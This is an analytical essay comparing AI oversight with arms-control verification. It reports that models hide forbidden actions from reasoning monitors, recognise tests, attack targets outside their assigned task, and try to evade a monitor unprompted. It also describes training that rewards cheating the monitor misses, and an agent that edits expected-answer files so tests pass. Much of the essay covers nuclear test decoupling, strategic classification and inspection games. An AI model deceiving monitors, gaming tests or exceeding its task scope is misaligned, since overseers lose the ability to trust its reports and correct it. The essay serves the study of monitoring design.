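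Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was less skilled at hiding forbidden actions when told to carry them out in secret. That is a weak basis for optimism about the next model. In UK AISI's simulated tests, recent models got past a monitor that saw only actions more often than earlier models did. Monitors that see both actions and reasoning, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, did worse on Astra than on Sol across most of the range OpenAI tested.

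### Why reasoning text is becoming weaker evidence

OpenAI's study of November 2026 examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of text written by other models affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control its reasoning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The better it predicted, the more it could solve without written reasoning, and some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on model-generated text could both increase a model's control over its reasoning.

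If this is right, making models more capable has the side effect of making their reasoning text less informative. However, OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Mowshowitz agrees that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts it explains all of it, because Astra's decline was larger than earlier trends suggested. Another possible cause is recurrent depth, a design that lets a model process the same text several times before it writes the next word. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra uses a little of this, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of computation in its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The company considers the effect on monitoring small, but outsiders cannot yet check this. The November results make architecture a plausible explanation for the first ability, but a less plausible one for the second.

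### Models that look clean without intending to

Training can also damage the evidence more directly. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 practice tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 80 of those cases, but not in the other 20. A monitor reads the reasoning, and the developer penalises the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm. The penalties make cheating that the model mentions rarer, but it still earns a reward when it cheats without mentioning it.

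After several rounds of training, the model might cheat on 50 tasks and mention it in only five. The monitor's alarms would have fallen by 94%, even though cheating had fallen by only half. The model would not need a plan to deceive anyone, because the training favours whatever the monitor misses. Arms inspectors rarely face this problem, since states do not normally learn to cheat through thousands of inspections.

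Misleading evidence that results from training may look the same to the monitor as deliberate deception. The distinction matters more for what the developer does next. Different training might reverse a problem that training caused, but a model that is reasoning about how to mislead its overseers might also respond strategically to the attempt to fix it.

OpenAI says it is fairly confident it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. Pachocki notes that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other models and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model rewarded for careful messages may carry the same habits into its reasoning.

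Developers sometimes have good reasons to train a model's reasoning. One method, process supervision, rewards a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, says this may make models safer but can also make their reasoning less useful to a monitor. The Forum leaves open the possibility that future research will show that the benefit outweighs this drawback.

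Some evidence suggests that developers can repair the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, another had learned to obscure it from a monitor, and the third had changed after further training on artificially written documents.

The researchers rewarded each model for reasoning that carried information about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Calculating it does not require a monitor's verdict, so the model gets no reward for satisfying a monitor.

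Monitorability improved in all three models, which is encouraging, but a text can predict an answer very well and still omit the motive for it. The experiments also used models that researchers had made worse in known ways, while the cause of Astra's decline is still disputed.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, according to Ifeng, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

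Good test results are weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking, as some drivers slow down only for speed cameras. Suppose a model commits no violations in 1,000 test runs. If it behaved as it would in real use, a tester could be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and those 960 provide no evidence about its normal conduct, only 40 informative runs remain. The tester could then be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

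That is the worst case. A model can consider whether it is in a test without changing what it does. Awareness of a test can also make results look too bad, because a model may act carelessly if it believes that a computer network is simulated and nobody can be harmed. UK AISI saw Astra attack simulated targets outside the scope of its task, and found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. The institute could not yet determine how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

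Apollo Research found remarks about evaluation in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. In the data-labelling test, Astra's falsification rate was 0.17%, far lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 out of 100. Apollo nonetheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for them.

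OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by making its test resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that models had already done for its employees and removed the final turn from each conversation. Sol and Astra each completed the missing turn, while another model simulated the responses of the software they used. To check the realism, OpenAI showed a judging model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. For Astra, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

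Even so, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. A monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, which were actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it recognised the test.

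This check can remove only the test awareness that a model writes down. As models learn to do more without written reasoning, researchers might find fewer remarks about tests even if the models recognise tests just as often.

### Ability under instruction and spontaneous conduct

Many of the most worrying results come from tests in which researchers told a model to evade its monitor. Such tests can show that a model is able to do so, but not that it would without being told. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasises that the models were instructed, and says that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. UK AISI likewise limits its finding about models controlling their reasoning to those given explicit instructions, and gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

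The objection is good if the question is how much harm a model is likely to cause, but weaker if the question is whether the monitor works. A developer most needs the monitor when its other beliefs about the model are wrong, and a model that never misbehaved would not need monitoring. For the same reason, a treaty inspector who found the host country friendly would still want to know whether that country could hide a missile.

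AI systems sometimes misbehave without being told to. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. There is less evidence that Astra evades monitors without being told to, but OpenAI saw some cases in which it tried to after learning only that a monitor was present, which Sol had not done.

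How good a model's record looks also depends partly on how accurate its monitor is. A monitor counted 34 violations for Astra and 73 for Sol, so some of the difference might be violations by Astra that it missed. To explain the whole difference, it would have had to miss more than half of Astra's violations while catching all of Sol's. That seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as deleting data, and Astra probably did behave better. But a developer cannot assume the full 53% reduction is real while its monitor is losing access to some of the evidence.

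A model that commits fewer violations may also have more of them go undetected if its monitor is weaker. Suppose an older model commits 135 serious violations in 100,000 tasks and the monitor misses 10% of them, which leaves about 14 undetected. If a newer model commits 63 in the same number of tasks but the monitor misses 30%, about 19 go undetected. The miss rates here are invented, but a developer needs to know both the violation rate and the miss rate to estimate how many violations go undetected.

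### How a model differs from a state under inspection

An AI developer can run experiments that arms inspectors cannot. It can rerun the same task thousands of times, as OpenAI did, and change one detail to see what difference it makes. For example, it can tell one copy of a model that a monitor is present without telling another. The UN could not test what Iraq would have declared in 1991 if it had expected stricter inspections.

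A developer can give each copy of a model the same test without letting it remember earlier tests, whereas Iraqi officials remembered what inspectors had looked for on their last visit. If a copy does something wrong, the developer can examine its internal activity, retrain it or withdraw it. An inspector who catches a state cheating has to persuade other governments to act, and in Germany's case they were unwilling to.

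These powers have limits. Retraining can teach a model to satisfy the monitor rather than to behave well, and inspecting a model's internals helps only if someone can interpret them. Reruns show how a model behaves in a reconstruction of its work, and the model may recognise that it is in a reconstruction. They also have to be done in advance, and a working agent can carry out many actions before a reviewer reads the first one.

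Much of an AI agent's work is text and code, so its misconduct may leave few traces beyond those it writes itself and the records other software keeps. A state building a weapon, by contrast, has to move trucks, machines and people, and it cannot alter every trace they leave.

A model may also learn about its monitor from its training data, before the monitor is in use. Indian engineers had to work out from an American protest what satellite analysts had noticed, but AI developers publish many of their methods and results, and later models can be trained on that text. Mowshowitz suspects that such text contributed to Astra's decline and points out that OpenAI's explanation does not address it. Nobody has shown this for Astra, but Bakker and Anwar's third model shows that training on documents can be enough to make reasoning harder to monitor. Developers could filter descriptions of their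 monitors out of the training data, although an agent with internet access might still find them later.

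## Choosing evidence that is costly to fake

If a monitored party will eventually learn what its monitor measures, the monitor should measure something that stays informative once the party knows. The best candidates are by-products of the forbidden act. A government can easily falsify a declaration, but any nuclear bomb it explodes underground will shake the rock. It can try to reduce the shaking, but that may take so much time, money and risk that the test is no longer worth holding.

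Nuclear testing shows how to estimate that cost, because scientists worked out how to hide an explosion and then tried it.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Seismometers pick up thousands of events that are not bombs, so a monitoring network has to identify events as well as detect them. Location and depth rule out most of them. The Office of Technology Assessment studied the problem for the US Congress in 1988. According to the *Executive Summary* of its report, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep for a bomb or in an implausible place for one.

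For the remaining events, seismologists compare types of wave. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, which mainly produces compressional waves that squeeze and stretch the rock. In an earthquake, two blocks of the Earth's crust slip past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. No single test is completely reliable, so analysts apply several.

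These differences are hard to fake. A tester could set off several bombs within a few seconds to imitate an earthquake, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that the imitation would work only at certain distances, and a seismic network has stations at many different distances. To hide a test in a real earthquake, the tester would have to predict one nearby, which nobody can do.

Mining explosions are a harder problem because they also push outward. Mining companies usually fire their charges in sequence, about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognisable pattern in the waves, but some innocent blasts lack it.

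Analysts can also misread a signal that nobody has faked. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that appeared to be 300 kilotons when analysts used a formula based on tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, so the same explosion looks larger elsewhere. Without a correction, Soviet tests would have seemed to break a treaty limit of 150 kilotons. With the best correction, a few estimates were still above 150, but no more than random error would produce if every test had complied.

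### Muffling a test in a large cavity

In 1959 the physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter proposed decoupling, a way to reduce the seismic waves from an underground nuclear test. In an ordinary test, the bomb sits in a narrow hole and the blast permanently deforms the surrounding rock. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the wall stays low enough for the rock to spring back. Most of the energy then heats the gas in the cavity, and much less leaves as seismic waves.

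Sykes (2000), in *False and Misleading Claims about Verification during the Senate Debate*, writes that Teller and Latter claimed a 300-kiloton explosion could be made to look like one kiloton. The claim was a major reason the United States sought only a limited test ban in 1963, which left underground testing legal.

The United States tested the idea in a salt dome in Mississippi. In 1964, a 5.3-kiloton explosion called Salmon created a cavity about 820 metres down. In 1966, a 0.38-kiloton explosion called Sterling took place inside that cavity. After allowing for the difference in size, analysts found that the cavity had made the low-frequency waves about 70 times smaller, less than a quarter of the reduction Teller and Latter had claimed.

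Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, so a tenfold fall in the size of the waves lowers the magnitude by one. An ordinary one-kiloton explosion registers at about magnitude 4.0, though this varies with the rock. Muffling that makes the waves 70 times smaller lowers the magnitude by about 1.8, to 2.2, about the same as an ordinary 14-ton explosion. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a network with stations inside the Soviet Union could detect events down to magnitude 2.0 to 2.5, but could reliably identify them only down to 3.5. Muffling could therefore turn an obvious bomb into an event that analysts might miss or be unable to identify.

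The cavity weakened high-frequency waves much less. At 20 cycles per second, Sterling's waves were only about seven times smaller than those of an ordinary explosion of the same size. High-frequency waves may not travel far enough for distant stations to record them, so a monitor needs stations close to possible test sites, and often the host's permission to build them.

### What it costs to muffle a test

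Fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt takes a cavity with a radius of at least 25 metres, or a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. The required volume is proportional to the explosion's yield, so five kilotons would need a cavity big enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. Making the cavity larger than required does not muffle the explosion further. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that muffling reaches its limit once the rock no longer deforms permanently.

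The tester has to dig this cavity without attracting attention. Another nuclear explosion could create it, as the Salmon test did for the Sterling test, but a cavity for a one-kiloton test would take an explosion of more than 14 kilotons, which nobody could hide. The usual alternative is to pump in water, dissolve the salt and pump out the brine. Sykes estimates that this takes about seven times the cavity's volume in water, or some 460,000 cubic metres for one kiloton, enough to fill more than 180 Olympic swimming pools. The tester must then dispose of the brine.

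Depth is a further difficulty because a shallow explosion can break through to the surface, while an air-filled cavity in salt deeper than about a kilometre slowly closes. The Soviet Union made 15 cavities at 1,100 metres near the mouth of the Volga to store fuel, and all of them collapsed because it did not fill them in time.

Hard rock is much more common than salt, but radioactive gas can escape through its many cracks. In 1993 American scientists exploded a kiloton of chemical explosives under the Nevada desert with two tracer gases added. Tiny amounts of the tracers came up along faults for months afterwards, and a monitor could detect similarly small amounts of xenon and argon from a nuclear bomb. The ground can also collapse. After a 1984 test in Nevada, a crater opened without warning, killing one man and injuring 14 others.

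A tester who builds too small a cavity may make the explosion easier to detect, because a slightly enlarged hole can produce stronger seismic waves than an ordinary one. Practice would help, but few countries have had any. Sykes knew of only two nuclear tests in air-filled salt cavities, Sterling and a partly muffled Soviet explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons in 1976. Many seismic stations recorded the Soviet test.

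People have disagreed sharply about how much these difficulties matter. When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, the majority leader argued that a 70-kiloton test could be made to look like a one-kiloton test. By the scaling above, that would take a cavity more than 200 metres across, over four times the volume of the largest cavity Soviet engineers had reported dissolving in salt. Sykes, who supported the treaty, thought muffled tests in hard rock would have to stay below a kiloton. The Office of Technology Assessment thought existing technology could probably produce a hard-rock cavity big enough to muffle one or two kilotons, and that cavities in salt might work for up to about ten.

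The difficulties of hiding a nuclear test help a monitor most if they rule out the tests a violator most wants. The physicist Richard Garwin told the Senate that a test useful for developing a hydrogen bomb would need about 10 kilotons, which is at or beyond the limit of plausible muffling. But according to the National Research Council, explosions below 100 tons can help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. The difficulty of hiding a test therefore protects well against a new hydrogen bomb but does little to prevent modest improvements to existing weapons.

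### The disputed event of June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020 and of muffling tests to hide them. China called the accusation groundless. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials put the event at magnitude 2.75. The organisation that runs the international monitoring network said it had recorded two tiny events 12 seconds apart but could not tell what caused them. It said both were far smaller than the explosions of roughly 500 tons that the network can detect worldwide.

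The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the area. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as in an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one group of tunnels from March and late June 2020 and saw no significant change. The tunnels are only part of a large site, and a test there might not have left any traces visible in satellite images.

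China's known tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, where the National Research Council expects muffling to reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of only 20 to 40. Based on magnitude alone, the 2.75 signal could therefore have come from a muffled explosion of several hundred tons, an ordinary one of roughly ten tons, or a small earthquake. Public evidence does not settle which it was, although the United States may have unreleased evidence. Inspecting the site might help, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force, which it has not.

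The United States is trying to get better at recognising such nuclear tests. In September 2026 it set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to collect data for its detection models (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*).

### Combining several signals

A monitor that can't rely on seismic waves alone can add other evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists seismic waves, radioactive material and satellite imagery as major sources of evidence about underground tests, and underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and electromagnetic signals as secondary ones.

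Multiplying the sensors' miss rates gives a valid combined rate only if a test that escapes one sensor is no more likely than any other to escape the rest. If that condition holds and, in trials, seismometers miss 20% of tests, gas samplers miss 30% and satellites miss 40%, then all three together would miss 2.4%.

To find the true combined miss rate, the designer has to check all three methods against the same tests. Suppose there are 100 tests and the seismometers miss 20. The gas samplers miss 12 of those 20, and the satellites miss nine of those 12. The combined miss rate is then 9%, nearly four times the result of multiplying the three separate miss rates.

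At worst, one tactic defeats all three sensors. A state that tests inside a working salt mine has an excuse for digging, and salt is suited to large cavities and has few cracks through which gas can escape. If this tactic accounts for all 20 seismic misses and also defeats the other sensors, the combined miss rate is 20%, no better than with seismometers alone. That rate assumes testers use a mixture of tactics. Once they all learn to use this one, it could approach 100%.

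A designer should prefer signals that are hard to suppress at the same time. A larger cavity muffles more of the blast from an underground nuclear test but takes more digging, which satellites may detect. The monitor can also concentrate on places where one tactic might defeat several sensors. Salt deposits have few earthquakes and little blasting, so even a small seismic event in one deserves attention.

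People who think muffling is impractical can make the same arithmetic mistake in reverse. Sykes points out that a tester must build the cavity secretly, contain the gas, avoid disturbing the surface and escape seismic detection. If each step had an 80% chance of success, multiplying would give a 41% chance of succeeding at all four. But a state with excellent engineers is likely to do well at every step, so its chance would be higher, while an inexperienced state's would probably be much lower.

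Combining evidence can also produce a false alarm. In August 1997 the United States observed activity at Russia's Arctic test site, and two days later seismometers recorded a small event in the region. American analysts first located it using only two stations, and the CIA issued an alert saying that Russia had probably tested a bomb. More complete data placed the event offshore, under the Kara Sea, and seismologists in four countries identified it as an earthquake. It was unrelated to the activity at the test site.

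### When people adapt to a known rule

Computer scientists study a more general version of this problem, called strategic classification. A designer publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on a measured feature, and people can spend money or effort to change that feature. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils based on the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

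In their model, the designer sets a rule first and the applicant then chooses the best response to it. An applicant changes the feature only if doing so costs less than acceptance is worth. The designer scores a point for each decision that matches the applicant's true quality, so the best rule accounts for how applicants will respond.

Hardt and colleagues tested this approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Some changes hurt spammers more than others. A spammer whose message links to malicious software can easily reword the message, but removing the link defeats its purpose. In simulations with even a small amount of gaming, rules that accounted for these differences were more accurate than a standard classifier. Like Kerckhoffs, the researchers expect secrets to leak, and they add that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They accept that some rules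 may still need secrecy.

The designer can respond to gaming by raising the threshold. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a true score of 50 or more deserves to pass. If people can raise their measured score by up to two points, those at 48 and 49 will also pass. Raising the threshold to 52 keeps them out, because they would need three or four extra points. But people at 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, now have to gain extra points they did not previously need.

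The harm is greater when some people find it harder to adapt than others. Suppose there are ten people at each score from 45 to 54, and the 50 people who score 50 or more deserve to pass. At each score, half the people can raise their score by two points and half by only one.

| Threshold | Undeserving people who pass | Deserving people who fail | Deserving people who pay to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
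| 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 52 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Thresholds of 51 and 52 both produce five errors, but at 52 all five affect deserving people who can't manage the second point. A school might reasonably choose 51, while an inspector might choose 52 if one missed violation would be a disaster.

Milli, Miller and colleagues prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) that this trade-off is quite general. Under their assumptions about costs, any threshold that is more accurate than one set by ignoring gaming also raises the cost of passing for deserving people. They show that this extra burden can fall most heavily on disadvantaged groups, and recommend weighing it against accuracy instead of choosing the most accurate threshold.

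A test ban places similar burdens on honest parties. If a monitor lowers its threshold for investigation from magnitude 4.0 to 2.2 to catch muffled explosions, it will have to examine far more earthquakes and quarry blasts. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that countries announce large chemical explosions in advance and sometimes admit inspectors. That would make it harder to disguise a nuclear test as mining, but innocent mining companies would have to deal with the paperwork and visits.

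Adapting to a rule is not always cheating. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies cases in which the action that raises a person's score also improves the quality the designer cares about. For example, a pupil who reads books to raise a score may also become a better student. The ideal signal for a monitor is one that the monitored party can improve only by complying.

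Designers also need to know roughly how people will respond, which can be hard to learn. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost but proved that, for others, even a nearly optimal rule is computationally hard to find. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that some rules a computer can learn from examples become impossible to learn once people respond strategically, even when the costs are very simple.

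### Records an AI agent does not write

An AI agent writes its own reports and reasoning, but other systems record many effects of what it does. Network equipment counts the data leaving a computer, a cloud provider measures processor time, and a storage system notes which files changed. A monitor can compare these records with the agent's account.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run 200 software tests, which normally take 20 minutes of processor time, and to fix any faults. The agent reports that all 200 passed. The records show only four minutes of processor time and a change to the file containing the expected answers. The agent may have reused saved results from an earlier run and corrected an error in the expected answers, but the monitor has two discrepancies to investigate.

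Processor time is stronger evidence when it is too low than when it looks normal. An agent can't run 20 minutes of tests in four minutes without some shortcut, but it could spend the 20 minutes on something else. If the developer is worried about unauthorised work such as training a large AI model, low use is reassuring because that training takes a great deal of computing. High use is harder to interpret, since the agent may be busy with its assignment.

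Network traffic is better evidence of large violations than of small ones. Suppose a model's files take up 500 gigabytes and the developer investigates whenever outgoing traffic exceeds its usual daily level by one gigabyte. Copying the model out without triggering an investigation would take at least 500 days. But a password is only a few characters long, so measuring traffic volume would not reveal its theft. The developer could lower the limit, but would then have to question more employees who have legitimate reasons to send large files.

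Records do not count as separate signals if one administrator account can alter all of them. Storing them on separate systems that the agent cannot write to makes it less likely that one action will compromise them all, but each system still needs protection against forged data.

Even accurate records can omit facts the monitor needs. The volume of encrypted traffic does not show what it contains. A record that an agent deleted a database does not show whether the user asked it to, so the monitor also needs the user's instructions. An agent that deliberately gives a company bad advice may use the same files, network traffic and processor time as one that gives good advice, so someone has to check the advice itself, perhaps by repeating its calculations or asking an expert who has not seen the agent's answer.

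## Deciding when to inspect and what to announce

Evidence that is hard to fake helps a monitor only if someone collects it, and few monitors can watch everything all the time. An arms inspectorate can pay for a limited number of trips, and an AI developer can have people review only a small share of what its agents do. The monitored party can also act when the monitor isn't watching, as India did when it prepared its 1998 nuclear tests between satellite passes.

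Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game. The inspector decides when to inspect and the monitored party decides when to violate, each knowing what the other wants but not what it will do next. The theory helps distinguish what an inspector can safely announce from what it must keep secret.

### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

In the simplest version there is one period, in which the monitored party chooses whether to commit a violation and the inspector chooses whether to inspect. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the monitored party, and the penalty for being caught is 50. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and catching a violation raises it by 20.

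Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspected, the party would always comply and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped, the party would start violating, and inspections would be worthwhile again. In the game's only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The inspector inspects 20% of the time, so a violation gains the party 10 and costs it 10 in expected penalties (20% of 50). The party violates 5% of the time, so an inspection costs 1 and brings in 1 on average (5% of 20).

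Now suppose the penalty doubles to 100. The inspector has to inspect only 10% of the time to keep the party indifferent, but the party still violates 5% of the time. That rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the value of a catch, both of which are the inspector's payoffs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, explain that a larger penalty or a smaller gain from crime changes only how often the inspector inspects. Raising the value of a catch from 20 to 50 would cut violations to 2%.

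Ishikawa and Fontanari tested whether the paradox survives less rational behaviour by simulating groups of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. In very large groups, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller groups, chance eventually eliminates either crime or obedience, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain from crime also works well, while penalties in between work worst.

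If inspectors are extremely scarce, the penalty stops mattering again. Crime that starts out rare then takes over, because inspectors give up looking for it. That result depends on inspectors learning only by copying each other. Once they have all stopped inspecting, nobody starts again, though a real agency could order them to resume. The simulation also fits fare dodgers better than treaties, which have few parties.

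The same paradox can arise when both players are AI systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to have an answer checked. Training rewards the auditor for catching bad answers and penalizes it for checks and false alarms. In equilibrium, the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and penalties, and a heavier penalty on the solver only leads the auditor to check less.

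One remedy is to adjust the rewards of both the solver and the auditor during training. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced confident but false answers on programming tasks by up to 52%. The result supports changing the auditor's incentives along with the solver's, but the experiment did not test a solver that tries to deceive the auditor.

### Four periods and one inspection

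Real inspectors usually have to spread a few visits over a long time. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods and the monitored party plans one violation. The party sees each inspection, so it can count how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the game to several violations that differ in value.

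In this example, the inspector can inspect in only one of four periods. If the inspector misses a violation, the party gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, these payoffs are reversed. If the party complies throughout, both sides get 0.

The solution works backwards from the last period. If the inspection is still unused then, the inspector uses it and the party complies. With two periods left, the inspector inspects with some probability p. A violation now gives the party 1 with probability 1 − p and −1 with probability p, or 1 − 2p on average. If the party waits, it can violate freely in the last period only if the inspector inspects now, so waiting is worth p. The two options are equally good when 1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3. Repeating the calculation gives 1/4 with three periods left and 1/5 with four.

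The table shows what the party can expect if it plans its violation for a particular period but takes advantage of an earlier inspection.

| Period | Chance of inspection if still unused | Chance the inspector has already used it | Party's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 − 1/5 = 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/2) = 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 + (3/5 × 1/3) = 3/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 + (2/5 × 0) = 3/5 |

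In the fourth row, the party violates if the inspector has already used the inspection and complies if not. All four plans are worth 3/5 to the party, so it gains nothing by choosing another period. The value of the game to the inspector is therefore −3/5.

Von Stengel's general formula covers n periods, m inspections and a penalty of b times the gain. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m). For a single violation worth 1, the inspector's expected loss is C(n−1, m)/s(n, m). In the example, s(4, 1) is 5, so the probability is 1/5 and the expected loss is 3/5. A second inspection would reduce the loss to 3/11, or about 0.27.

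Von Stengel proves that the best inspection probabilities are the same however many violations the party intends, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its reward. The inspector therefore doesn't need to know whether the party has already committed an undetected violation. This is useful because an inspector who skipped a period usually doesn't know what happened in it.

### Announcing a random plan

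In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler noticed that the inspector does better by announcing its random plan and sticking to it, an approach now called inspector leadership. He imagined spinning a roulette wheel in each period to decide whether to inspect. The monitored party knows the odds but not where the ball will land.

The one-period example shows why this helps. Without an announcement, the party has to violate occasionally in equilibrium, because otherwise the inspector would have no reason to inspect. But an inspector who has committed to a rate will inspect at that rate even if the party always complies. At 21%, the expected penalty is 10.5 against a gain of 10, so a rational party always complies, and the violation rate falls from 5% to zero. Commitment also removes the paradox about penalties. If the penalty doubled, a rate just above 10% would be enough to deter violations.

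In the four-period game, the inspector announces the same odds as before: 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and then certainty. Von Stengel shows that the party complies until the inspector has used the inspection, then violates. The inspector uses it in one of the first three periods 60% of the time, and in those cases the party still gets away with a violation.

That is poor protection, but better than without the announcement. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, since the agreement has failed either way. By von Stengel's formulas, without an announcement the party would attempt a violation about 94% of the time, and the inspector would catch it only about 17% of the time.

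An inspector with an announced plan may never catch anyone, which can make a good inspectorate look useless. Public transport agencies face a similar choice. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspections, discusses how uniformed inspectors deter fare evasion, while plain-clothes inspectors may catch more evaders, and attributes the difference to passengers' awareness of the risk. An agency that judged its staff only by the number of catches would favour plain clothes, even if more people then travelled without paying.

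The remaining weakness in the four-period plan is that the number of visits is fixed, so the party can count them. A penalty of nine times the gain would reduce the chance of a violation to 3/13, or 23%, mostly because the inspector would save its visit for the last period. Another solution, which von Stengel suggests exploring, is to agree on an inspection rate instead of a number. If the wheel selects each period for inspection with the same probability, regardless of earlier visits, inspections never run out. With a penalty equal to the gain, the rate would have to be just over 50%, or about two inspections in four periods. With a penalty of nine times the gain, it would have to be just over 10%, or fewer than one inspection on average. The inspector would need a flexible budget because the number of visits would vary.

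### When the plan deters and when it fails

Inspector leadership depends on several assumptions:

- The inspector really is bound by its plan. After years of compliance each visit looks like a waste, and a government may be tempted to cut the budget.
- Every inspection finds any violation in that period and never raises a false alarm. If inspections found only half the violations, the rate in the one-period example would have to rise from 20% to 40%.
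- The party believes the odds and weighs gains against penalties roughly as the inspector expects.
- Someone will impose the penalty, which the Allies were reluctant to do to Germany in the 1920s.

The third assumption is especially doubtful for AI agents. Penalising an AI system usually means adjusting it in training to make a behaviour less likely, and Agarwal and colleagues use the word "incentive" only in that sense. An agent trained this way may comply without calculating anything. Telling it that 20% of its work will be audited might also have little effect if its training has given it no reason to care.

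Committing to an announced plan is not always best, even when everyone is rational. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, study cases where the enforcer can see how serious a violation is and can undo some of the harm by finding the culprit, as with an oil spill or a theft. An enforcer that commits to the same effort for every case deters violations but wastes effort on small ones. If it waits and responds to each case, offenders may keep their violations small to avoid attention. They find that waiting is better when penalties are low, and that committing is better when extra investigation adds little to the marginal cost. Their argument is weaker when a violation is hidden or irreversible, such as a secret bomb or a stolen copy of an AI model.

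An inspector also has to choose how much to rely on frequent checks and how much on severe penalties. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the problem of people who game a published rule. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate some assets at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects the exaggeration, the applicant loses an acceptance worth 1 and pays a penalty of 1.

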